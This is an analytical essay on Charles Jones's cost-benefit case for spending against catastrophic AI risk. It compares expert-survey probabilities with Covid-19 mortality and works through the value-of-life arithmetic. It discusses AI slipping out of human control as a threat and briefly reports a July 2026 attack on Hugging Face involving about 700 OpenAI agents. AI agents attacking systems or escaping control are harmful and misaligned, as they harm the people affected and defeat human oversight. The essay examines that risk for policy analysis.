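# Expert estimates of catastrophic AI risk over the next decade and their use in cost-benefit analysis

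## The claim and the terms it uses

Many people who work on artificial intelligence (AI) think it could cause deaths on a very large scale, and governments have to decide how much to spend on preventing that. For familiar hazards, such as road accidents or air pollution, they use cost-benefit analysis, which means estimating how much harm a measure would prevent, converting that harm into money and comparing it with what the measure costs. This requires a probability. Officials can take one from past records for road accidents, but no such records exist for an AI catastrophe, so the probabilities come from asking people. Their estimates differ, in one comparison by a factor of more than a hundred.

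*How Much Should We Spend to Reduce A.I.'s Existential Risk?*, by the Stanford economist Charles I. Jones (2025), uses such a probability to work out how much to spend. Jones considers the risk that people might use AI to do harm, for instance to invent a virus far deadlier than smallpox, and the risk that an AI much more capable than humans might slip out of their control. He compares these risks with Covid-19, when the United States in effect spent about 4 percent of its gross domestic product (GDP, the value of what an economy produces in a year), mostly through lost economic activity, to deal with a mortality risk of roughly 0.3 percent. He writes that many experts believe catastrophic risks from advanced AI "over the next decade are at least this large", so spending a comparable amount could be worthwhile.

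Jones used the same words in a draft of January 2025 and in the working paper that followed in March. The version published as a chapter of *The Economics of Transformative AI*, *How Much Should We Spend to Reduce AI's Existential Risk?* (2025), changes the period to "over the next decade or two". This is a weaker claim, since a 0.3 percent risk within ten years implies at least that much within twenty, but not the reverse. It is also closer to the arithmetic of the working paper, which does not use a single period. In that paper, Jones calls a 1 percent risk over two decades a reasonable benchmark, runs his model with a baseline of ten years, and calculates an annual budget for a risk that arrives in ten to twenty years.

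The argument has four links:

1. Experts' probabilities: many experts put the risk of an AI catastrophe in the coming decade (or two) at 0.3 percent or more.
2. The comparison with Covid-19: Americans gave up about 4 percent of GDP in the face of a risk of that size, so a similar sacrifice against AI would be in line with what they have already done.
3. The value placed on lives: US policymakers value a life at around 10 million dollars, which makes it worth 100,000 dollars a person to remove a 1 percent risk of death.
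4. The spending figure: spread over two decades, that sum comes to about 5 percent of GDP a year, if the spending works.

The Covid-19 comparison and the value placed on lives are separate ways to arrive at a budget, so a reader who rejects the pandemic as a precedent can still accept the calculation that uses the 10 million dollars. Jones chose the 1 percent in that calculation himself. It is lower than the typical answers in the survey he cites, and he calls the range around it, 0 to 2 percent, relatively conservative.

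Two economists have commented on the paper in detail. Judith Chevalier (2025), in *Existential AI risk*, finds it hard to dispute the paper's core conclusion that society should be investing significantly against the threat. Danial Lashkari, in *Discussion of "How Much Should We Spend to Reduce AI's Existential Risk?"*, calls the paper admirably bold. Both also raise doubts, and it helps to know which step of the argument each doubt concerns, because an objection to the survey doesn't affect the value placed on a life, or vice versa.

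### Experts' probabilities

When data are lacking, researchers can ask specialists for probabilities by a set procedure. This is expert elicitation, and the procedures vary a good deal. One of the more elaborate is the Delphi method. Saeri, Graham and colleagues (2026), in *Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence*, used it in late 2025 to put 24 kinds of AI risk to 272 experts over three rounds. The experts gave ratings and reasons anonymously, read one another's answers and could then revise their own. The rounds are meant to clear away disagreement that comes only from misread definitions and to leave the real disagreement standing. They cannot show that the final numbers are right. Saeri and colleagues say as much: their averages summarise what experts believe and are not calibrated frequencies. (Forecasts are calibrated when the events happen about as often as the stated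 probabilities imply, so that things given a 10 percent chance occur about one time in ten.)

In a plain survey, respondents answer once and don't exchange reasons. *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI* (Grace, Stewart and colleagues, 2024) reports a survey, conducted in the autumn of 2023, of 2,778 researchers who had published at leading AI venues. It is the only survey Jones cites for what experts believe. In his August 2025 slides, the only support for the words "at least this large" is a single entry, a survey median of 5 percent.

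In that survey, Grace and colleagues put three versions of the extinction question to different groups of respondents. Two versions gave no date and the third asked about the next 100 years, so none asked about the next decade. The medians were 5 or 10 percent, depending on the wording. They may well be compatible with a 0.3 percent risk by the mid-2030s, but to get from them to Jones's sentence, a reader has to add an assumption about how much of the risk falls in the first ten years. Other studies ask about dates as near as 2030 and are better evidence for this link.

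Who counts as an expert also matters. AI researchers know the technology, but Grace and colleagues point out that their respondents are not known to be unusually good at forecasting. Some studies therefore add superforecasters, people who were highly accurate in earlier forecasting tournaments, usually on short-term geopolitical questions. They may know much less about AI. For *Results from an adversarial collaboration on AI risk*, the Forecasting Research Institute brought together 22 participants who disagreed about AI. The concerned participants, all specialists in the field, gave a 20 percent chance of an AI-caused existential catastrophe by 2100, while the sceptical ones, mainly superforecasters, gave 0.12 percent. The institute chose these people because they disagreed, so the gap doesn't show how much opinion varies in general. Still, the sceptics' estimate for the whole century is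 lower than the 0.3 percent that, according to Jones, "many experts" exceed in their estimates for a single decade.

Lashkari lists biases that could distort the answers to a survey of this kind, including overconfidence, sensitivity to how a question is framed, and the tendency to think an event likely because examples come easily to mind. He also quotes Thomas Dietterich, a former president of the Association for the Advancement of Artificial Intelligence, who complained that many of the survey's questions are asked from the perspective of people already worried about existential risk. Lashkari also raises a question that even a perfect survey would not settle, which is whether a planner should use one probability or prepare for the worst within a plausible range when nobody knows which probability is right (economists call this ambiguity).

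### The comparison with Covid-19

Jones's pandemic figure of 0.3 percent is a mortality rate, while survey respondents give the probability that some event will happen, so the two can't be compared directly. Expected mortality, which is the probability of an event multiplied by the share of people it would kill, puts them on one scale. A 5 percent chance of human extinction is an expected mortality of 5 percent, while a 5 percent chance of an event that kills one person in ten is an expected mortality of 0.5 percent.

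Even the answers to the survey that Jones uses cannot be converted directly into expected mortality. The survey's questions cover extinction "or similarly permanent and severe disempowerment of the human species", and people might survive such a lasting loss of control over the future. Someone who answered 5 percent may have had mostly survivable outcomes in mind, in which case the expected mortality is lower than 5 percent by an unknown amount.

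Studies also set very different thresholds for what counts as an AI catastrophe. For *Forecasting Major Risks from AI* (2026), the Forecasting Research Institute surveyed AI experts, superforecasters and members of the public in May and June 2026. It asked separately about a harmful event with at least 50 deaths and a global disaster that kills more than a tenth of humanity. The last column of the table below gives the probability each event would need to match Jones's 0.3 percent if it killed only as many people as its threshold requires.

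| Study | What counts as a catastrophe | Period | Probability needed for 0.3 percent expected mortality |
|---|---|---|---|
| Forecasting Research Institute, smaller event | At least 50 deaths, or 100 billion dollars in damages | By the end of 2050 | Out of reach even if the event is certain |
| Saeri and colleagues | More than 1 million deaths, more than 100 billion dollars in losses, or intangible harm on the scale of a civilisation | Late 2025 to late 2030 | Out of reach: a certain event gives about 0.01 percent |
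| Forecasting Research Institute, global catastrophe | More than 10 percent of the people alive at the start of a five-year period die by its end | By 2030, 2050 and 2100 | 3 percent |
| Grace and colleagues | Human extinction, or similarly permanent and severe disempowerment | No date, or the next 100 years | 0.3 percent, if everyone dies |

A headline that experts see "a 10 percent chance of AI catastrophe" could describe a 10 percent chance of one million deaths or a 10 percent chance of extinction. The first is 100,000 expected deaths among roughly eight billion people, an expected mortality of about 0.001 percent, or less than a two-hundredth of the pandemic figure. The second is an expected mortality of 10 percent, more than thirty times the pandemic figure. The thresholds are minimums, and an event that passes one million deaths might kill a hundred million, but the answers don't show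 how far above the threshold the respondents expected the death toll to be.

The money thresholds add a further difficulty, because one million deaths and a loss of 100 billion dollars with no deaths both satisfy the same definition. At 10 million dollars a life, the deaths amount to a loss of 10 trillion dollars, a hundred times as much. The Forecasting Research Institute notes that losses from cyber-enabled crime reported to the FBI came to nearly 21 billion dollars in 2025, so five such years would reach the 100 billion. Saeri and colleagues concede that the levels of harm in their scale may not be equivalent and that experts may have focused on whichever was easiest to quantify. Their probabilities are useful for ranking AI risks against one another, which was the study's purpose, but cannot be used as a mortality risk in Jones's argument.

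Even if the units match, the pandemic may be a poor precedent. Lashkari observes that Covid-19 clearly caused individual deaths and that the costs of fighting it were well defined, whereas the AI risk is more speculative and it is less clear what the money would be spent on. Chevalier points out that people who stayed at home in the pandemic reduced their own risk most of all, and that a government that paid for vaccines could give them to its own citizens first. A country that pays to prevent an AI extinction, however, protects everyone on Earth, whether they contribute or not. We may therefore learn little about what Americans would give up to prevent one from what they gave up to save American lives. Jones grants that the analogy has many limitations, and sees little sign that the 4 percent was the right amount.

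### The value placed on lives

The calculation with the 10 million dollars uses the value of a statistical life, a standard tool of cost-benefit analysis, and does not depend on the pandemic. This value is the amount of money people give up for a small cut in their risk of death, divided by the size of the cut. Suppose 10,000 people would each pay 1,000 dollars to remove a 1 in 10,000 chance of dying this year. Together they would pay 10 million dollars to prevent, on average, one death, so the value of one statistical life is 10 million dollars. This is not a price for any particular person, and people can use the figure without believing that a human being is worth exactly that much. Gilson (2026) explains in an article for Stanford's business school that the federal government generally applies this figure when it sets health, safety and environmental rules.

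Jones multiplies 10 million dollars by the 1 percent risk of death to get 100,000 dollars. This is a person's willingness to pay, the most he or she would give up to avoid that risk. The sum is larger than annual GDP per person in the United States, which is about 85,000 dollars, but it protects all the years a person has left, perhaps forty or more.

The figure comes from settings such as road and air safety, where some people die and the rest carry on. Applying it to extinction assumes that the loss of everyone equals the sum of the individual losses, which both Chevalier and Lashkari question. Chevalier checks it against what the United States has spent on deflecting asteroids, another danger that could end civilisation. She roughly estimates that this spending implies a value of about 0.75 million dollars a life, a tenth of the benchmark she takes from Jones. The public may care less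 about extinction than the sum suggests or, as she also allows, people may find very small probabilities hard to judge and so put little pressure on governments to spend. One could also argue that the sum is too low, because it leaves out everyone who would have been born later. Jones gives future generations no weight in his main calculation, so his case rests on people alive today.

### The spending figure

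Spread over twenty years, 100,000 dollars is 5,000 dollars a year, or about 6 percent of GDP per person. Over ten years, it is nearly 12 percent. Jones rounds these to 5 and 10 percent. The choice between "a decade" and "a decade or two" changes the annual budget by a factor of two, even if the estimated risk stays the same.

These amounts are what it would be worth paying to eliminate the whole 1 percent risk. Setting a budget also requires some idea of mitigation effectiveness, meaning how far a given amount of spending lowers the probability of catastrophe. If no amount of money lowers it, the right budget is zero, however valuable the lives. Jones labels the calculation "incomplete so far" in his slides for this reason. He then builds a model that includes effectiveness, and his headline figure falls to at least 1 percent of GDP a year in most of the scenarios he considers, which Gilson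 puts at more than 310 billion dollars. Jones describes a lower figure, a third of 1 percent of GDP or about 100 billion dollars, as "straightforward to justify" on his closing slide.

Lashkari doubts that spending on safety can be separated so neatly from the decision to build AI, because most of the proposals he looked at for reducing the risk would also affect how companies develop the technology. If so, part of the cost is slower progress, which a safety budget does not include. Chevalier questions who would pay. Jones does not name a body to do the spending, and if a few rich countries did it, the others could benefit from the protection for free, or even press ahead with riskier AI while their rivals held back. Chevalier was writing in September 2025, when Congress and the President had maintained spending on asteroid defence in the 2026 budgets but cut spending on AI risk.

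## What the pandemic figure of 0.3 percent measures

The 0.3 percent is a rounded death rate for the United States. Jones takes his figures from the website Worldometer, which at the end of 2024 listed 1.3 million American deaths from Covid-19 and more than 7 million worldwide. In a population of about 333 million, 1.3 million deaths are 0.39 percent, so his figure is somewhat low. Elsewhere in the paper he puts the Covid-19 level at roughly 0.5 percent. Seven million deaths among 7.8 billion people are only about 0.09 percent, so a much smaller AI risk would match the pandemic's worldwide death rate, at least by official counts.

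Official counts miss many deaths, especially where hospitals and disease surveillance are weak. Statisticians therefore estimate excess deaths, the difference between all deaths in a period and the number expected from earlier trends. The World Health Organization (WHO) estimated 14.8 million excess deaths for 2020 and 2021, according to Madhav, Oppenheim and colleagues (2023) in *Estimated Future Mortality from Pathogens of Epidemic and Pandemic Potential*. That is 2.7 times the 5.42 million deaths countries reported, or 0.19 percent of the world's population rather than 0.07 percent. The estimate is ten times the reported figure for India but only a tenth higher for the North Atlantic countries. Some of the excess came from overloaded hospitals or causes unrelated to the virus, and Madhav and colleagues consider 11 to 12 million direct deaths consistent with the WHO's work. The estimate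 also stops a year before December 2022, when China ended its strict controls and deaths there rose sharply, so the full toll is higher.

All of these figures count actual deaths. But "a mortality risk of roughly 0.3 percent" could also mean the deaths expected in 2020 if nobody had taken precautions, or the deaths expected from pandemics in the coming decade. The AI claim is harder or easier to satisfy depending on which of these meanings Jones's readers have in mind.

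### Deaths without precautions

The 1.3 million Americans died even though people stayed at home and, later, got vaccinated. Jones writes that the country spent 4 percent of GDP to address a risk of 0.3 percent, but 0.3 percent is the risk that remained after the spending, and it was smaller than the danger people were reacting to in the spring of 2020.

Hall, Jones and Klenow (2020), in *Trading Off Consumption and COVID-19 Deaths*, used two estimates of it. The higher one came from Imperial College London, whose researchers projected that three quarters of the population would catch the virus and about 1.1 percent of those infected would die, which makes 0.81 percent of everyone. The lower one, 0.44 percent, rested on an antibody study in Indiana that put deaths at 0.58 percent of infections. Hall and colleagues then asked what share of one year's consumption people would give up to avoid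 these deaths. Their approximate answer is a simple product:

share of a year's consumption ≈ δ × v × LE

Here δ is the extra mortality, v is the value of a year of life measured in years of consumption (they use 6), and LE is the number of years the victims would otherwise have lived (14.5 on average). With δ at 0.44 percent, the product is 38 percent. That overstates the answer, because each further cut in consumption hurts more than the one before. When they allow for this, the answer is 28 percent, or 41 percent with the Imperial College estimate.

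In his 2025 paper, Jones gives this result as 28 percent of GDP, but the original figure is 28 percent of consumption. Consumption is about two thirds of GDP, so the equivalent is closer to 18 percent of GDP. The figure is also the price of avoiding all the deaths, whereas Americans gave up 4 percent and still lost 1.3 million people.

If the benchmark is the danger without precautions, the risk from AI has to be at least 0.44 percent, and perhaps 0.81 percent, to be "at least this large". I think this reading fits the spending best, since people in 2020 could only act on the danger as they saw it then. Jones's model also starts from the AI risk that would exist if nobody spent anything on reducing it.

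### Deaths from pandemics in the coming decade

The expected mortality from pandemics over the next ten years depends on the chance of another one like Covid-19. Madhav and colleagues simulate the next year 100,000 times, each time drawing a pathogen's properties from probability distributions and letting it spread through a model of the world's population and travel. They estimate a yearly chance of 2 to 3 percent that a pandemic at least as deadly as Covid-19 begins. If the yearly chance p stays the same, the chance over ten years is 1 − (1 − p)^10, or 18 to 26 percent. The simulated pandemics at this frequency kill roughly 20 to 35 million people, or 0.3 to 0.45 percent of humanity, including unreported deaths. The ten-year chance of a pandemic that kills at least 10 million people is 35 percent.

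A 25 percent chance of a pandemic that kills 0.3 percent of people gives an expected mortality of about 0.08 percent for the decade. An AI risk a quarter the size of the one Jones names would match it. The threshold may be lower still, because *Intensity and frequency of extreme novel epidemics* (Marani et al., 2021) puts the lifetime chance of experiencing a pandemic like Covid-19 at about 38 percent. Over a life of 73 years, that is only about 6 percent a decade, although Marani and colleagues think the chance may double in the coming decades. The journal published a correction in March 2023, so I would treat this as a rough figure.

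However, multiplying by Covid-19's death rate assumes that no future pandemic will be worse. The influenza of 1918 killed up to 5 percent of the world's population. Averaged over pandemics of every size, the simulations give 2.5 million deaths a year from respiratory diseases, or 3.2 for every 10,000 people, which adds up to about 0.32 percent of the population in a decade. Pandemics with more than 50 million deaths are only 1.4 percent of the simulated events but account for 68 percent of the deaths. So 0.3 percent is a reasonable estimate of the pandemic risk in the coming decade, but only by coincidence. Jones's sentence would then mean that AI is at least as dangerous over the next ten years as all the natural respiratory pandemics in the model combined.

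This average is much less certain than the count of past deaths. It depends on pandemics larger than any in recent experience, and outsiders can't rerun the model because the code is proprietary. In *Pandemic risk*, Fan, Jamison and Summers (2017) estimated an average of about 720,000 deaths a year from influenza pandemics, less than half of the 1.6 million in the newer model. *Global health 2050*, a report by the Lancet Commission on Investing in Health, relies on the newer model, so it isn't an independent check. The average may also be too low. In a later version of their work, Madhav and colleagues call their results a lower bound because the results exclude insect-borne diseases, pathogens unknown to science, laboratory accidents and deliberate releases. Excluding deliberate releases does help keep pandemic risk separate from AI risk in the comparison, because Jones counts a virus that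 someone designs with the help of AI as an AI risk.

The table gives the chance of an AI catastrophe that would match each benchmark. For extinction, this chance equals the mortality figure.

| Benchmark | Mortality, and matching chance of extinction | Matching chance of an event that kills one person in ten |
|---|---|---|
| US deaths from Covid-19, to the end of 2024 | 0.39 percent (Jones: 0.3) | 3.9 percent (Jones: 3) |
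| Reported deaths worldwide, to the end of 2024 | 0.09 percent | 0.9 percent |
| Excess deaths worldwide, 2020 and 2021 | 0.19 percent | 1.9 percent |
| US deaths to expect without precautions | 0.44 to 0.81 percent | 4.4 to 8.1 percent |
| A Covid-scale pandemic in the coming decade | 0.08 percent | 0.8 percent |
| All respiratory pandemics in the coming decade | 0.32 percent | 3.2 percent |

Suppose someone estimates a 0.2 percent chance that AI will wipe out humanity within ten years. This person agrees with Jones that the risk is "at least this large" if "this" means the risk from another Covid-scale pandemic, but disagrees if it means the share of Americans who died of Covid.

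But anyone who uses the lower threshold of 0.08 percent also has to lower the spending figure of 4 percent of GDP. Americans gave up that much in response to a pandemic that had already arrived, not to the risk of one. If willingness to pay rises in proportion to the risk, a 25 percent chance of a pandemic within ten years would justify spending about 1 percent of one year's GDP, or 0.1 percent a year for a decade.

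### What the 4 percent of GDP was

Jones treats the loss of nearly 4 percent of GDP as a payment for safety. That loss is some evidence of what safety was worth to people if they chose to give up the income, but if governments forced them to, it mainly reflects what officials were willing to order.

One of the two papers he cites for the loss, Goolsbee and Syverson's *Fear, Lockdown, and Diversion* (2020), addresses this question. It used location data from almost 45 million mobile phones to count customers' visits to 2.25 million American businesses between 1 March and 16 May 2020. Visits fell by about 60 percent from the start of March to mid-April. Officials issued stay-at-home orders just when people were becoming frightened, so a before-and-after comparison would attribute nearly all of the fall to the orders. Goolsbee and Syverson therefore compared businesses in the same commuting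 area on either side of a border between jurisdictions. In the Quad Cities, for instance, Moline and Rock Island in Illinois were under an order, while Davenport and Bettendorf across the river in Iowa were not. Visits fell sharply on both sides of such borders, and the orders explained only about 7 of the 60 percentage points.

Other patterns in the data suggest that people stayed away because they feared infection. Visits began to fall before most of the orders took effect, fell further where more people had died, and fell most at the busiest shops. When states and counties lifted their orders, visits rose by only about 5 percent.

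This is good evidence that Americans mostly stayed away from shops by choice in those eleven weeks, but weaker evidence about the 4 percent. The study measures visits, not GDP, and leaves out places such as factories, where customer visits are a poor measure of output. The comparison also misses any effect an order had on both sides of a border, for example if the news from Illinois frightened people in Iowa. Evidence from other countries is mixed. König and Winkler (2021), in *COVID-19*, studied GDP in 42 countries over the first three quarters of 2020. In some of their regressions the death rate played an important part in the decline, while in others lockdown strictness mattered more.

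Even a voluntary loss of GDP doesn't quite measure what people were willing to pay for safety, because nobody knew how much safer it would make them. Fernández-Villaverde and Jones, the other source for the GDP loss, point out that New York City, Lombardy, Madrid and the United Kingdom had both high death rates and large economic losses, probably through some mixture of bad luck and policy mistakes. A larger loss of output therefore doesn't necessarily mean more protection. The dates also don't match, because both papers are from 2020 but the count of 1.3 million deaths runs to the end of 2024.

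Jones writes in his conclusion that it "made sense" to spend the 4 percent, though he does not claim it was the right amount. He doesn't calculate whether it was worth spending, but a rough check is possible. Four percent of GDP is about 1.1 trillion dollars at the income level he uses. Hall and colleagues value a year of life at 270,000 dollars, so 14.5 years per victim come to about 3.9 million dollars, and the precautions would have had to prevent roughly 290,000 deaths to be worth the money. Hall and colleagues cite an early estimate that social distancing saved 1.24 million lives. If it saved even a quarter of that number, Jones's conclusion is defensible, although GDP leaves out some costs, such as lost schooling. It remains unknown whether 2 percent or 8 percent would have been better, and using the pandemic as a precedent for AI spending would require knowing that.

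### Comparing a death rate with a chance of extinction

A pandemic that is certain to kill a random 0.3 percent of the population and a 0.3 percent chance that everyone dies both give each person a 3 in 1,000 risk of death. Expected mortality is therefore the same in both cases. The method of Hall and colleagues would also give the same willingness to pay to avoid either one, because it adds up the welfare of individuals one at a time.

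Covid-19 mostly killed older people, and the median victim was around 75. An extinction would also kill children and young adults, and Jones estimates that the average American has perhaps 40 years left. In years of life lost, 0.3 percent of the population losing 14.5 years each is equivalent to a chance of about 0.11 percent that everyone loses 40. An AI extinction risk well below 0.3 percent could therefore cause as large an expected loss of life-years as the pandemic did.

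It is less clear how to account for everyone dying together in an extinction. A death rate of 0.3 percent would kill about a million Americans and leave more than 330 million alive, whereas a 0.3 percent chance of extinction would most likely kill nobody but could kill everyone. Hall and colleagues assume that consumption and mortality return to normal after a year, which is a sensible simplification for a pandemic but cannot hold after an extinction. The same problem arises on a smaller scale with ordinary diseases. Madhav and colleagues expect pandemics to kill around 2.4 million people in an average year, about as many as common infections of the lungs and airways do. They still argue that governments should plan at least as hard for pandemics, because deaths that come all at once can disrupt an economy more than the same number spread evenly over the years. If that is right, expected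 mortality understates how bad an extinction would be even for people alive today.

Expected mortality also excludes people who would have been born later. This matters little for Covid-19, because there were still future generations after it, but it may leave out most of what an extinction would destroy. In a variant of his main calculation, Jones adds one future generation as large as the present population and values each life in it at twice the remaining life of an average American today, which triples what is at stake. The chance of extinction that matches a 0.3 percent death rate then falls to 0.1 percent, or to about 0.04 percent after also adjusting for the age of the pandemic's victims.

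## Surveys of AI researchers and public statements

Jones compares his pandemic benchmark with expert beliefs about AI, which he takes from the 2023 survey by Grace and colleagues. The survey is one of a series that Katja Grace has led since 2016 for AI Impacts, a research group in Berkeley. Comparing its answers with 0.3 percent requires deciding how much of the risk falls in the next ten years and how much of it is a risk of death. The comparison also depends on how much the answers reflect the wording of the questions and who replied.

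### The survey of 2023

Grace and colleagues collected the names of about 21,800 people who had published in 2022 at one of six leading venues (five conferences and a journal). They found working email addresses for 18,459 of them and received 2,778 responses, or 15 percent. In a pilot, many more people replied when offered $50 than when offered nothing, so they extended the offer to everyone. They kept the invitation vague about the topic to avoid attracting mainly people with strong views on AI risk.

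Extinction came up twice in the survey. Every respondent received a question about the long run, which began by assuming that high-level machine intelligence will exist at some point. This term means unaided machines that do every task better and more cheaply than human workers. Respondents then divided 100 percent probability among five outcomes for humanity, from extremely good to "extremely bad (e.g. human extinction)".

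At the end of the survey, each respondent also received one of three more direct questions, chosen at random. The general version asks for the probability that "future AI advances" cause human extinction or a similarly permanent and severe disempowerment of the species. The loss-of-control version gives "human inability to control future advanced AI systems" as the cause of the same outcome. The hundred-year version adds "within the next 100 years" to the general one.

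| Question | Respondents | Median | Mean | Share who gave at least 10 percent |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Long run, if high-level machine intelligence exists (2023) | 2,704 | 5 percent | 9 percent | 38 percent |
| General version (2023) | 1,321 | 5 percent | 16.2 percent | 47 percent |
| Loss-of-control version (2023) | 661 | 10 percent | 19.4 percent | 51 percent |
| Hundred-year version (2023) | 655 | 5 percent | 14.4 percent | 41 percent |
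| All three direct versions together (December 2024) | 1,489 | 10 percent | 18.2 percent | 51 percent |

The means are mostly two or three times the medians because a minority of respondents gave very high answers. The median is more useful for assessing Jones's claim that "many experts" put the risk above a certain level, since at least half of the respondents gave the median answer or a higher one. A planner who thought every respondent equally likely to be right would use the mean instead.

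The median of 5 percent got most of the attention. According to Scientific American's *AI Survey Exaggerates Apocalyptic Risks*, the headlines in early January 2024 all reported that researchers see a 5 percent chance of AI wiping out humanity. They left out disempowerment, which the survey had combined with extinction. In AI Impacts' *FAQ* on the survey's methods, Grace counts this combination among the survey's significant limitations. She sees some evidence that literal extinction accounts for only a small share of the probability, because some respondents wrote about other outcomes in their comments.

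### The survey of December 2024

Grace's team ran the most recent survey in the series in December 2024 and published the results in September 2026. According to *Nem csak a techcégek lázadói félnek* (2026), an article on the Hungarian business news site Portfolio, the team wrote to 19,874 addresses of people who had published at the same six venues in 2023. About 10 percent responded, and 1,580 people remained after the team removed those it had invited by mistake. On the general version of the extinction question, the median estimate was 10 percent and the mean was 18.3 percent. A quarter of those who answered any of the three versions put the risk at 25 percent or more.

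The median doubled from 5 to 10 percent, but the underlying shift was probably small. People tend to answer in round numbers, so a median can jump from one round number to the next when only a few of them change their minds. In 2023, 46 or 47 percent of those who answered one of the three versions gave at least 10 percent, and in 2024, 51 percent did, which was enough to raise the median to 10 percent. The mean for the general version rose only from 16.2 to 18.3 percent.

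The answers are also nearly two years old, so they predate the events of 2026, such as the July attack on the AI company Hugging Face, in which about 700 of OpenAI's AI agents took part. Portfolio adds that, in the team's view, the sample probably contains too few researchers from the leading AI companies, because these companies publish less and less at the six venues. It is hard to tell from the survey whether these researchers are more worried than their colleagues elsewhere.

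### From a century to a decade

The simplest way to turn a century's risk into a decade's is to assume a constant hazard, the same chance in every year, as in the calculation for pandemics. If P is the probability within 100 years, the probability within ten years is

1 − (1 − P)^(1/10)

With this formula, 5 percent becomes about 0.5 percent, and the mean of 14.4 percent from the hundred-year version becomes about 1.5 percent. A risk of 0.3 percent in every decade adds up to about 3 percent in a century. At least half of the respondents to the hundred-year version put the risk at 3 percent or more, so under a constant hazard they agree with Jones that the coming decade's risk is at least 0.3 percent.

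But this risk includes disempowerment, so the median answer implies an expected mortality of 0.3 percent only if about three fifths of the 5 percent is the risk that everyone dies. If Grace is right that this share is low, the median answer may fall short of Jones's benchmark. The mean is less sensitive to the share, because it still implies 0.3 percent if only a fifth of the probability is the risk of extinction.

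Converting the mean instead of each answer also introduces an error. If nine people say 5 percent and one says 90 percent, their mean is 13.5 percent, which converts to 1.4 percent a decade. Converting each answer first gives nine figures of 0.5 percent and one of 21 percent, with a mean of 2.5 percent. A few very high answers pull up the survey's means too, so 1.5 percent is too low as the respondents' average for a decade, provided they all assume a constant hazard. Medians do not have this problem, because the conversion keeps the answers in the same order.

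The formula does not apply to answers without a date, which include those to the general version of the question and the published figures for 2024. Treating them as answers about the next 100 years is rough but probably tolerable, because respondents seem to place most of the risk within that period. In 2023 the mean was 16.2 percent without a date and 14.4 percent with the hundred-year limit, and a gap of that size between two random groups could well be chance. Treated this way, the 2024 median of 10 percent implies about 1 percent for a decade, and the mean of 18.3 percent implies about 2 percent.

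There is little reason to expect a constant hazard, though. Most of the scenarios behind these answers involve systems far more capable than those of 2023, so the risk in a given decade depends on when such systems arrive. The risk could later fall if people learn to control them.

The 2023 survey's data on timing allow rough alternatives to assuming a constant hazard. Grace and colleagues combined the respondents' forecasts into a 10 percent chance of high-level machine intelligence by 2027 and a 50 percent chance by 2047. A straight line between these points gives 22 percent by 2033. The median answer to the long-run question was a 5 percent chance of an extremely bad outcome if such machines exist. If the catastrophe followed soon after their arrival, the risk by 2033 would be 22 percent of 5 percent, or 1.1 percent, which is twice the figure under a constant hazard.

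The median respondent saw a 10 percent chance that AI vastly better than humans in every profession would exist two years after high-level machine intelligence, and a 60 percent chance after thirty years. The chance that such AI exists by 2033 is then about 3 percent. If the danger instead comes only from such AI, the decade's share of the risk falls to roughly 0.2 percent, slightly below Jones's benchmark.

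Both calculations are crude, and the timing forecasts they use are unreliable. Respondents who were asked for the year when high-level machine intelligence would have a 50 percent chance of existing put it 17 years away, while those who gave probabilities for fixed years implied 34 years. The forecast date was 2047 when Grace and colleagues asked about the automation of all tasks and 2116 when they asked about all occupations, and they cannot explain the difference. In the 2024 survey, the two dates were 2042 and 2098. If respondents really expect capable AI sooner than they did in 2023, more of the risk they describe should fall in the coming decade, but a calculation that assumes a constant hazard cannot reflect that.

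### Wording and answer format

Grace and colleagues assigned the three direct questions at random, so any difference between the groups comes from the wording or from chance. Respondents gave higher probabilities for extinction caused by losing control of AI (median 10 percent, mean 19.4 percent) than for extinction caused by AI advances in general (median 5 percent, mean 16.2 percent). This is inconsistent, because the general question already includes loss of control and its answers should be at least as high. A gap this large is unlikely to be chance, and the smaller 2022 survey had the same pattern. Perhaps naming a specific way for things to go wrong makes the outcome easier to picture, which is one of the biases that Lashkari warns about.

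By contrast, the mean answer to the question about the long run was surprisingly low, at 9 percent. Respondents had to assume that high-level machine intelligence exists, which one would expect to raise their answers, and "extremely bad" is a broader category than extinction or permanent disempowerment. The most likely explanation is the format, because respondents had to divide 100 percent among five outcomes, and whatever they gave to the worst had to come from the other four. Some may also have thought that AI could destroy humanity before it can do every human task, and counted that risk only in the direct questions, but this seems unlikely to explain the whole gap.

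The loss-of-control version gives some support to Dietterich's complaint that the questions are written from a worried perspective. AI Impacts disputes the idea that the survey dwells on extinction, pointing out that half of the respondents answered questions about everyday risks such as misinformation and inequality before the survey mentioned extinction, and that the direct question came last. More generally, it argues that the main finding does not depend on one choice of words, because four different questions all had medians of 5 or 10 percent. That is a good defence of the medians, but it doesn't help someone who wants to use a mean, because the means range from 9 to 19.4 percent.

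Ezra Karger and colleagues at the Forecasting Research Institute found a much larger effect when they asked college graduates about the risk of extinction from AI in different ways. In one condition, participants first read about rare events unrelated to AI, such as being killed by lightning (given as a 1 in 300,000 chance), and then had to answer in the form "1 in X". According to Grace and colleagues, answers differed by a factor of almost a million depending on how the question was asked, enough to turn 5 percent into about 1 in 20 million.

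If AI researchers were as easy to move, their medians would be worthless for a cost-benefit analysis. Grace and colleagues concede that a similar effect might apply to their respondents, but expect that training in AI and in quantitative work makes it weaker. AI Impacts gives several further reasons for doubt:

- Someone who believes in a risk of 0.0001 percent and feels obliged to enter a whole number would naturally enter 0 or 1, not 5.
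- Many respondents gave answers well above 5 percent, and it would be strange if all of these stood for minuscule risks too.
- Respondents who had thought a lot about the social impact of very capable AI gave similar or somewhat higher answers than the others, although they had presumably had more occasion to compare it with other rare events.
- Only one experiment has found the effect, as far as Grace knows, and nobody has shown that the lower answers are more accurate.

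These replies answer the theory that people round tiny numbers up better than they answer the possibility that many respondents have no settled number in mind and make one up to suit the format. In that case, neither 5 percent nor 1 in 20 million reflects a settled belief. The examples of lightning deaths may have pulled the graduates' answers down, just as a scale from 0 to 100 may pull answers up. Repeating the experiment with AI researchers, and varying the examples and the format separately, would help to resolve this.

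Estimates also depend on what counts as a catastrophe. Saeri and colleagues set the threshold far below extinction, and the experts they surveyed gave 18 of 24 AI risks a more than 10 percent chance of reaching it from 2025 to 2030 alone.

Other pollsters don't ask for probabilities. In October 2026, Cybernews asked 103 AI researchers how plausible it was that a self-improving AI would pose a major risk to humanity within five years. Playtech's *Cercetătorii avertizează asupra celui mai mare risc al AI* reports that 30 percent found it very plausible, 33 percent somewhat plausible and 8 percent not at all plausible. Five years is much closer than a century to the period Jones uses. But "somewhat plausible" could mean a 1 percent chance to one researcher and a 40 percent chance to another, so these answers give no probability to use in his calculation.

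### Who answered

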